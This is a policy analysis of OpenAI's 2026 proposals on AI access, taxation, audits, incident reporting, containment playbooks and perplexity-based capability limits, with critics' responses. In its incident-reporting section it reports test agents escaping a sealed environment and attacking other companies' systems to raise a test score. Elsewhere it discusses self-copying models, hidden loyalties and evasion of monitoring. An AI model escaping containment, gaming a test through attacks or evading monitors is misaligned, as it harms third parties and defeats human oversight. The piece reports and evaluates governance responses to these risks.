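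OpenAI's usage figures show that ChatGPT is widely used, but much less so for work. About one in six internet users worldwide used it every week, as did more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. But only 30.4 percent of messages from individual accounts concerned work, and 45 percent of those were requests to do something rather than questions or thoughts. So about 14 percent of all messages from individual accounts were requests to do a work task. The overall share is probably higher, because the data exclude company accounts and the coding agent Codex.

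The gap between companies is larger. The tenth of OpenAI's client firms that use AI most heavily produce far more AI output per user than typical firms, and they also make more use of tools built around the model. Among their weekly users, 21 percent used plugins, which add tools and connections to other software, and 19 percent used skills, which are saved instructions for a recurring job. At typical firms, the figures were 9 and 3 percent. Output is a poor measure of benefit, since one agent running overnight can write more than an office full of people asking short questions. Still, all these firms already have access, so cheaper subscriptions would not close the gap between them.

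The September paper overlaps with the April one, but the overlap is uneven:

| Subject | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of access | Useful, affordable AI | Agents "within reach of every person" |
| Worker voice | A formal say in how AI is used | Mentioned, without details |
| New businesses | Micro-grants, model contracts, shared back office | Computing credits, technical help, easier registration |
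| Savings from AI at work | Shorter hours, pay or benefits | A share reinvested in training and job moves |
| Safety net | Extra support with automatic triggers | "Transition assistance" |
| Taxes on capital or automated labor | Several options | None |
| Public Wealth Fund | A stake for every citizen | None, only "pathways to ownership" |
| Energy | More power lines; data centers pay their own way | More energy and data centers |

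OpenAI also suggests that governments become major customers for AI agents, create apprenticeships in which people learn a trade while supervising AI, and track wages and new businesses as well as the number of users. Companies would measure whether employees gain more authority to solve problems. OpenAI warns that a worker managed by agents has less agency than one who builds with them.

The most important difference is that the September paper leaves out the taxes. Its G20 audience does not explain the omission well, because the G20 endorsed a minimum tax on multinational companies in 2021 and is one of the few places where governments could agree not to undercut each other on taxing AI profits. OpenAI did not withdraw the earlier ideas. The September paper links to them, and the June agenda mentions tax modernization, public wealth funds, portable benefits and adaptive safety nets, though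 not shorter hours. But ministers who read only the September paper would find a plan for spreading products like OpenAI's and very little about redistributing the profits.

The new level of access would also cost much more. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and at that rate $240 would cover 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. Most people need far less than an AI researcher, and prices may fall, but putting "agents within reach of every person" is a much bigger commitment than putting a chatbot in every library.

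### Whose product would a subsidy buy?

OpenAI sells AI, so it would profit if access to AI became a right. Even Searchlight, which likes many of the April ideas, describes the company's financial interest in broad adoption as "existential". *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that the comparison with electricity works against the company, because the New Deal brought power lines to rural Americans, whereas OpenAI would have government pay for access to a private product.

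The history of rural electrification partly supports OpenAI's case. The Rural Electrification Administration mostly lent money to farmer-owned cooperatives, which built the lines. It also financed loans for wiring and for appliances, which private manufacturers sold. The New Deal did therefore create demand for private products, but the customers owned the network. AI subscribers would own nothing, and the seller could raise the price once they depended on the service.

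A subsidy can serve the public even if OpenAI profits from it. Supermarkets profit from SNAP, and it still feeds people, partly because recipients can choose where to shop. An AI subsidy should likewise let recipients choose their provider. Malta offers a choice of two products, but Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI may benefit whichever product people choose. Lehane's essay and the September paper both support letting users move their data between providers. That would make it easier for subsidized customers to leave OpenAI, if governments required it in their contracts.

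The evidence on unequal use supports some public help but suggests that subscriptions should not be its main form. Even in the trial that gave office workers free access to Copilot, about a fifth were not using it in the second half of the trial. Malta's course may therefore be more useful than the subscription that comes with it. However, OpenAI's comparison of firms covers only its own customers, and people who have never used AI may well need access first.

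Libraries could provide both access and teaching. OpenAI's April paper names them as access points. In *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a university librarian objects that the paper gives libraries no role in governance and includes little about preventing concentrated control of chips, data and cloud services. Libraries already negotiate as a group with publishers over academic journal prices, and they could do the same with AI companies.

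With public computing capacity, the subsidy would not be tied to any one company's model. A government would buy or rent the chips, and schools, researchers and startups would run whatever they liked on them. According to Tech Policy Press, a California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024 would have allowed this. The approach suits people who build AI tools, but a shop owner needs a finished application and training in how to use it. The government would also have to keep replacing expensive hardware.

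Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be a better fit. A library system could pay any hosting company to run one and change hosts if the price went up. It would have to arrange its own security, updates and child protection. These models also usually trail the best closed ones, but that matters little if the right covers only useful, affordable AI, as OpenAI proposed in April. The right might instead cover the most capable agents, which only large institutions may be able to afford, according to the September paper. In that case, only a few companies could supply them, and OpenAI would be one of the main recipients of the public money.

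## Audits, incident reports and emergency plans for dangerous AI

OpenAI's "Right to AI" does not extend to the most powerful models, and much of the April paper's second half is about keeping those models under control. OpenAI wrote of the risks from superintelligence that "without effective mitigation, people will be harmed". Crews (2026) quotes this passage in *Welcome to the Machine* to attack it. He writes for a free-market think tank and sees plans like this as a way to control society. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, however, called the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting good ideas, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

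Audits, incident reports and emergency plans are the most concrete of the nine ideas in this half, and governments had rules on all of them by December 2026. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

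| | OpenAI's April paper | US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Standards and auditors first; audits of a few models later | Illinois: yearly independent audits from 2028 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Incident reports | To a designated authority; no deadline | California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| Emergency plans | Coordinated playbooks; no new legal powers | California: companies publish how they respond to incidents | The Commission can demand that a company withdraw or recall a model |
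| Maximum fine | None | New York: $1 million for a first violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $900 million, or 900 times New York's fine for a first violation.

### Audits for a few models

In its newsletter, OpenAI suggested developing standards, building up a network of auditors and preparing "for a future where a narrow set of highly capable models" need audits before and after release. So it did not ask for mandatory audits right away. According to The Decoder, the audits would apply to models that could materially increase chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

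On August 18, about four months after publishing the proposals, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework.

OpenAI did not specify who would choose and pay the auditors, how long an audit could take, or what would happen to a model that failed. The last omission matters most, because an audit that cannot block a release provides information but leaves the decision to the company. Under a licensing system, a company could not release a model until a regulator approved it.

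OpenAI settled this point in June, when it published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this "reverse federalism", because Congress would turn the three state laws into national rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models, but it would not "approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. States would lose the power to regulate the same risks.

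The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likes this arrangement because testing by a civilian agency is less likely to turn into licensing. Mowshowitz also thinks that a sufficiently alarming result would make the government and the companies act even if the law did not require it. That may be true of an extreme result, but if the result were borderline, the company that wants to sell the model would decide whether to act.

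Illinois's law goes further than OpenAI's April proposals because it sets a start date for audits. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York rely mainly on safety frameworks that the companies write and publish themselves. Tech Policy Press points out that the 2024 California bill OpenAI opposed would also have required outside audits and incident reports.

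The nearest deadline comes from the White House accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. Because the companies hire their own auditors, the auditors also have a reason to keep them happy, which is a familiar problem in corporate accounting.

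### Incidents and near-misses

OpenAI also wants companies to report incidents, misuse and near-misses to a designated authority so that others can learn from them. The reports would not be a basis for punishment. Near-misses include cases where a model showed "concerning internal reasoning, unexpected capabilities, or other warning signals" but did no harm, according to the paper as quoted by The Decoder. OpenAI did not name the authority, set a deadline or propose a penalty for failing to report.

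An incident at OpenAI three months later shows why near-misses are worth reporting. On July 21, the company revealed that agents it was testing had escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and attacked the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

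California's SB 53 might not have required a report of the break-in at two technology companies during a test. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count too, but not in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior. The EU AI Act might not cover the break-in either, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's April proposal would cover it, so on this point the proposal is broader than the law, though less binding.

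The promise not to punish is harder to keep. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A company that expects such a lawsuit has good reason to report as little as possible. American aviation addresses this problem by having pilots send near-miss reports to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that could fine them. That protection does not cover accidents or crimes. OpenAI's proposal would need a similar distinction between warning signs that a company can report without punishment and attacks on someone else's computers.

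Companies also have to notice a near-miss before they can report it. They can spot concerning reasoning only if a person or another AI system reads what the model writes while it works through a problem. OpenAI's August post includes plans to expand this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, also called for common reporting protocols between countries.

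### Plans for AI that nobody can recall

OpenAI proposes "containment playbooks" for dangerous AI systems that are already beyond their developers' control. This could happen if someone publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if a system starts copying itself. OpenAI warns that such systems "cannot be easily recalled", according to The Next Web. Governments and companies would agree on containment steps in advance, as they do for cyberattacks and epidemics.

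If a stolen model were running on rented computers in several countries, the company that built it could do only part of the work of responding. The developer could help others recognize the model, cloud companies could close the accounts, and banks could freeze the money that pays for them. Software makers would have to fix any weaknesses the model was exploiting. OpenAI did not say who would declare an emergency or who could order a cloud company to shut down a customer. It also set no date for having a plan ready.

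Existing rules are weakest here. California requires companies to explain how they would respond to a critical incident, but each plan covers only one company. The European Commission can demand a recall, which works for a model that runs on its developer's servers but can't remove copies people have already downloaded. California alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face went on for more than two days, even though the agents came from a known company that could be expected to cooperate.

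### The other safety ideas

Several of the remaining ideas are about who controls AI and whether outsiders can check how they use it. The "AI trust stack" would let people verify where AI content and actions came from without tracking everyone. For example, an AI tool might attach a digital signature to an image, and a news site could check it. This works better for proving something is genuine than for catching fakes, because a forger can use a tool that adds no signature.

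OpenAI suggests high reliability standards for government use of AI and updated transparency laws. It wants clear rules on when logs of officials' exchanges with AI systems count as federal records that agencies must keep. If an agency used AI to reject a disability claim, for example, those logs could show whether officials followed the law. OpenAI supports legal limits on government use in general, but neither its newsletter nor The Decoder lists a use it would ban.

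OpenAI proposes that AI companies check their models for "hidden loyalties", meaning secret training that makes a model favor a particular person or group. Companies would also protect their systems from insiders, so that no faction could "quietly use AI systems to concentrate power". This is a danger if a few people control agents that can do the work of thousands. But OpenAI does not say who would investigate if the faction were the company's own leadership. Making the company a public benefit corporation would not be enough, because its directors would still oversee themselves.

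OpenAI proposes giving the public a say in how models behave through published behavior rules and representative panels, but does not say whether companies would have to follow the panels' advice. It also proposes an international network of AI institutes that would run joint evaluations and coordinate responses to crises, and could later become a formal body. This network would build on the links that several governments had already formed between their AI safety institutes in 2024.

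### From safeguards to limits on capability

Most of the April measures assume that companies will keep building more capable models, and deal with the consequences. OpenAI moved away from that assumption during the autumn. In September, it called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. This requirement would apply much earlier than an audit before release.

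Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went furthest on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they gave human control as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026) quotes their two principles: superintelligence should face "evolving limits" on how smart it becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

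The justification is also new. The audits proposed in April would look for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. A model could therefore pass every audit and still be too capable to build. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

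They want the limits to be shared because a company that stops alone falls behind. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes concludes that the post amounts to saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, but it is too harsh on the principle, which is much stricter than anything in the April paper or in current law. Competitors that agree to hold back their products might also need protection from antitrust law.

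### How OpenAI would measure the limit

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model learns in its first stage of training, called pretraining, by predicting the next fragment of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next)

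perplexity = e^loss

Lower values are better. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's figures for loss, measured on OpenAI's own private code. The other columns follow from those figures, assuming natural logarithms.

| Point in OpenAI's history | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin solving open math problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
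| Next expected jump in capability | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that many AI methods mainly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so better prediction is the progress to watch. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also has an advantage over computing power, which California and the EU use to decide which models their rules cover. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, it can build a better model and stay within a computing limit, but not within a perplexity limit. A METR staff member makes a similar point in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

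### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main problem with a limit based on loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

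Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a lab could change its training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the finished model. If a limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

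Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers an outside estimate of how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov compared freely downloadable reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Over time, these improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for all models, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a fixed limit, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models. The slowdown could also be smaller, because labs that could improve only through later training would probably get better at it.

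Each lab also measures loss on its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. The same model might score 0.70 at one lab and 0.80 at another, so a common limit of 0.70 would not mean the same thing for both. An independent tester could solve this by running every model on the same secret text, but the labs would have to give the tester access to unreleased models.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also discusses independent testers and evaluators who work inside the labs, which both OpenAI essays leave out, according to The Rupture Brief. These measures could support a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

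## How the paper was received, April to summer 2026

Many of the paper's first readers doubted OpenAI's motives more than its ideas. On April 6, the day the paper came out, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman based on a year and a half of reporting (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*). The headline of the 16,000-word article, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, was a question about whether Altman could be trusted (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). The reporters drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found rival companies. Farrow and Marantz called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (Semafor, 2026, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*).

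OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, at a valuation that *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* puts at close to $1 trillion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, wrote that Altman often uses hype to change the subject when he is in trouble (Marcus, *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*). OpenAI may have chosen the publication date with the article in mind, but the paper was probably not a hurried response, because the company's researchers had joined the work on it early.

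Altman's honesty matters for the proposals that depend on OpenAI telling the truth, such as voluntary reports of near-misses, and for forecasts that outsiders cannot check. It does not affect whether wage insurance works.

### Old ideas and missing mechanisms

Soribel Feliz, who advised the U.S. Senate on technology policy in 2023 and 2024, told Goldman that she had heard all of OpenAI's ideas before. The Senate held nine forums on AI policy while she worked there, and she said of the ideas, "I have it in my handwritten notes!" She credited OpenAI with writing them down and did not think they were wrong, but she complained of a gap between naming solutions and "building real mechanisms to achieve them".

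*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* claims that every proposal matches a bill that has already failed. This fits much of what OpenAI proposes on the economy, but not newer ideas such as containment playbooks. Portable benefits, for example, had appeared in think-tank papers since at least 2015 and in a 2019 Senate bill.

The age of the proposals is a minor weakness, since old ideas come with evidence, such as four decades of dividends in Alaska. But if Congress has repeatedly declined to pass something, the obstacle is probably political, and OpenAI did not explain how to overcome it. The company defended the proposals as only a starting point. That was reasonable in April but less so by September, when its paper for G20 ministers left out taxes.

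Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones, which he called "even more floaty and high-level". The company's January 2025 Blueprint supports his view, since it contained no proposals for new taxes or payments to citizens.

Calvin also thought the authors had good intentions, as did Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. Both doubted that this would be enough. Bourgon wondered whether the authors would eventually leave, as earlier OpenAI employees had, after deciding the company did not share their values. Calvin asked whether they would stay involved once the work moved from general principles to lobbying. Nguyen (2026) reports in *OpenAI made economic proposals* that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

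### OpenAI's interest in the outcome

Lucia Velasco, a senior economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She still thought people should take the paper seriously, because most governments treat AI as a technology problem when it is a structural change in the economy. She wanted other people to finish the conversation OpenAI had started.

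The choice of topics partly supports her view. Nemitz, a former European Commission official, points out that the paper does not mention antitrust enforcement or data protection law, two areas where stricter rules could be expensive for OpenAI, though it does call for AI that preserves privacy. But the paper also suggests higher corporate taxes and a special charge on lasting AI profits, which would cost OpenAI money if Congress adopted them. A purely self-serving agenda would be unlikely to include these proposals, although the company did not promise to campaign for them.

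In Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy in the form of policy. He noted that OpenAI asks for structured public input into how AI behaves but could introduce this at its own company now. He also accused OpenAI of handing its safety research to governments. The company had promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but the team got only 1 to 2 percent before OpenAI dissolved it.

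That history is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's promises about safety, and for governments to do some of the testing themselves. Salvaggio's label suits the sections on access to AI and on starting businesses, which would bring OpenAI customers, but not the proposals for audits or taxes on capital, which would not.

Even the Axios columnists who interviewed Altman for the launch were wary. Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, called the paper "as much corporate strategy as policy" and an attempt to shape regulation early. They also thought it historic for a leading AI executive to admit that capitalism as it stands might not be enough. Axios disclosed that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, which has helped pay for some of its local newsletters.

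The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* claims that OpenAI wrote the paper for a party that might win the November midterm elections. Higher taxes on capital and a larger safety net resemble Democratic proposals. But President Trump had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, and a Republican senator was sponsoring a bill on portable benefits. If OpenAI was trying to win over Democrats, it had mixed results. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Michigan Democrats had clashed over Governor Gretchen Whitmer's appearance with Altman at a data center site.

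On June 1, OpenAI responded in general terms to such suspicions in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It wrote that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI, "not any one company or organization". That position is close to what Velasco wanted, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

### "Regulatory nihilism"

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman. On this view, OpenAI can support large reforms that are not about to pass while resisting smaller rules that legislators could pass now. Kevin Callinan, the head of the Irish trade union Fórsa, argued in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?* that a national wealth fund is much harder to enact than safety standards, and that the longer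 the reforms take, the longer companies operate without constraint.

If Leicht is right, OpenAI can be expected to oppose rules that have a realistic chance of becoming law. That prediction fits its opposition to California's 2024 safety bill but not its May 2026 endorsement of Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits of large AI developers and became law two months later. OpenAI made the endorsement in *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of its policy newsletter that also backed a federal bill on children's online safety. OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had used the newsletter to endorse legislation.

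"Nihilism" therefore seems too strong. OpenAI accepts some binding rules, although the federal law it proposed in June would not let the government's testing body block a release. Leicht's criticism is more convincing on the economic half of the paper, since neither of the bills OpenAI endorsed in May would tax or redistribute anything.

Leicht suggested that the AI industry could show it was serious by using its political money and lobbying skills to support the agenda. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in April that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI (Angelo, 2026).

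### What unions wanted instead

OpenAI's comparison with the New Deal annoyed several critics, who pointed out that workers had fought for it. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* lists strikes in which police, soldiers or company guards killed workers, from Homestead in 1892 to Republic Steel in 1937. Callinan makes a similar argument and counts one mention of unions in OpenAI's 13 pages.

They are right about labor rights. The 1935 law that protects collective bargaining passed despite strong opposition from employers. Social Security, passed the same year, is a less clear case, because executives from General Electric and Eastman Kodak sat on the council that advised on it. Companies can evidently help design a safety net, but they are less likely to volunteer to give workers more bargaining power, and OpenAI's paper does not propose that they do.

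Callinan supports many of the individual ideas, including shorter hours, but wants unions to negotiate them as rights. As an example of what happens otherwise, he cites Ireland's health service, which consulted more than 30 organizations on its AI strategy but none that represented its workers.

American unions also cared more about control over AI at work than about payments afterwards. In *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* (2026), a coalition led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups asked Congress to protect workers from employers' use of AI, warning about discrimination and the loss of workplace rights. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, was skeptical when Mueller asked her about AI companies giving shares to the government. She said this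 had not been the unions' vision of a better economy.

A union contract can limit how an employer uses AI, but it can't do much for someone who has never been hired. A public dividend would reach that person without giving her any say in how AI is used.

### Objections from the free-market side

Jack Nicastro, writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, liked two of the ideas. He thought portable benefits would make it easier to change jobs, and that model contracts and shared office services would help people start companies. He opposed higher taxes on capital, citing research from the Cato Institute that links higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents (Nicastro, 2026, *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*).

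He also thought the government could not be trusted with a wealth fund, since state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt. But those plans owe retirees fixed pensions, and much of the debt exists because governments promised more than they paid in. A fund that pays out only a percentage of its value cannot build up that kind of debt, though politicians could still misuse it.

Crews, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objected to the whole approach. He calls it "misalignment by design" when a government funds, regulates and buys from the same companies, because AI would then serve political priorities. According to the institute's *CEI Report*, he also thinks that AI should make people less dependent on government programs, and that plans like OpenAI's would instead finance a larger welfare state.

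Greater independence is plausible for people who own shares or whose skills become more valuable, but much less plausible for someone with no savings whose work AI can do more cheaply, which is the case OpenAI is worried about.

Crews also expects subsidies and government standards to entrench the dominant companies, a concern that critics on the left share. Nemitz suspects that audits could shut out all but rich companies. OpenAI proposes audits for only a narrow set of models, which would spare small developers, but a new competitor would still have to pay for them once it caught up with the leaders.

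### Filling a gap, and fitting together

Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, was the most enthusiastic about the paper's scope. He called it "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything policymakers had produced and blamed both parties for leaving the subject to technology companies. He also warned readers to expect self-interest in the proposals.

Most of the proposals in "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" were already available elsewhere. Senators Kelly and Sanders had both published plans for AI and jobs in the autumn of 2025, and Marinescu had proposed an adaptive safety net. OpenAI's contribution was to put taxes, ownership, working time and safety rules into one document and to get a great deal of attention for it.

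Nick Vincent, a computer scientist who studies how people can use their data as leverage, argued that several of the proposals reinforce one another. He thinks the technology behind the "AI trust stack" could also verify what went into a model, including who supplied the training data and who tested the results. Workers produce much of the testing data when an employer introduces AI. If they could prove its value, they would be better able to demand a say at work or a share in a public fund.

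The idea is attractive, but much of it is Vincent's own. OpenAI describes the trust stack as a way to check AI's outputs and actions, and paying or crediting the people behind the data would go well beyond that. Tracing data back to individuals would also make the privacy problem harder to solve, which Vincent partly acknowledges.

### Congress and the public

Altman took his case to Congress on June 3. He planned to meet Sanders, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson, and both Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, according to Semafor. Sanders was already promoting a plan to put half of the leading AI companies' shares into a public fund. Senator Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, wanted to halt new data centers until their owners agreed to pay for their electricity and water and build their own grids, Euronews (2026) reports. Sanders and Hawley both wanted firmer obligations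 than OpenAI had suggested.

Altman also said that month that AI's impact on jobs "has been less than many people in our field expected". This weakens the case for acting immediately on the most expensive measures, but not the case for preparing them, since OpenAI's argument concerns AI systems more capable than those of early 2026.

Polls suggest that voters were open to far more redistribution than OpenAI proposed. In a poll Gizmodo reported earlier in 2026, 55 percent would hold technology companies financially responsible for American jobs that AI eliminates. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about business, asked whether everyone should benefit directly from AI companies' wealth. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about Sanders's plan in June, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*. Some respondents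 learned that Sanders supported it, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). In *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, Verasight let people choose any of seven requests to policymakers.

| Proposal | Support | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth | 65% | JUST Capital |
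| AI companies must give half their stock to a public fund | 69% | Verasight |
| The same, naming Sanders as a supporter | 64% | Verasight |
| Tax AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend | 39.9% | Verasight, list of seven |
| Free retraining | 37.3% | Verasight, list of seven |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% | Verasight, list of seven |
| Do nothing | 8.7% | Verasight, list of seven |

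The form of the question probably explains much of the difference between 69 and 40 percent. People often agree with a single proposal that sounds fair, but fewer choose it when they see alternatives. Respondents who support handing over half of a company's stock may also not have considered the effect on investment or on their own retirement accounts. The list is therefore the better guide to people's priorities. On it, a dividend ranks only slightly ahead of retraining and unemployment benefits, which are cheaper and could start sooner.

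### Where the grant money went

Neither OpenAI's June update nor its grant announcement in August summarizes the more than 400 responses to the April paper, so it is hard to tell whether the comments changed anything.

The 14 recipients named in the August announcement share $1 million in cash, or about $71,000 per project, and up to $1 million in API credits, which are prepaid use of OpenAI's models. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* had mocked the credits as a coupon for the company's own store. That essay puts OpenAI's yearly revenue at $25 billion, which is about $1 million every 21 minutes.

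Small grants can still pay for useful policy research, and several projects address details that the April paper left out:

| Open question | Recipient | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| When should extra support begin? | American Enterprise Institute, with the Urban Institute | Three levels of disruption, with indicators and matching policies |
| Which taxes would work best? | Tax Foundation | A comparison of options as income moves from wages to profits |
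| How would portable benefits work? | Progressive Policy Institute | A full design, including "livelihood insurance" |
| Who should own the assets? | ECIPE | A comparison of employee ownership, pension funds and wealth funds |
| How would households use payments? | Nanyang Technological University | AI simulations, checked against the effects of past policies |
| When is AI out of control? | Institute for Security and Technology | Warning signs and steps for escalating a response |
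| How can countries share warnings? | Nuclear Threat Initiative | A legal study and a system for sharing information on biological risks |

Broad changes in an occupation would trigger the livelihood insurance, so officials would not have to prove that AI had caused a particular person's layoff. They would still have to define the occupation and how large a change would count.

The other projects range from state energy policy to an AI system for organizing patient records in Brazilian public hospitals. All 14 run for six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027, so there were no findings as of December 2026.

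OpenAI also funded skeptics of its proposals. The Tax Foundation opposes higher taxes on automation. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which received the energy grant, had told Nicastro that expanding existing safety-net programs was the wrong approach. On the application form in *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), OpenAI invited projects that would "develop, evaluate, or challenge" its proposals.

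But OpenAI also required applicants to choose one or more of its own proposals on the form, and said it would look for "direct engagement" with them. A researcher who wanted to study antitrust, which the paper leaves out, would have had trouble meeting these requirements. None of the recipients is a union, and none of the project summaries mentions a shorter working week. Velasco's worry about who sets the agenda therefore applies to the grants too, even though the recipients are free to disagree with OpenAI.

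### The Washington workshop and the Foundation's program

The workshop opened in May. OpenAI had announced it in July 2025, nine months before the paper, as a base for its policy work and a showroom for its products (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals and show off products*). It has demonstration stations where policymakers can try the company's tools (Hoodline, 2026).

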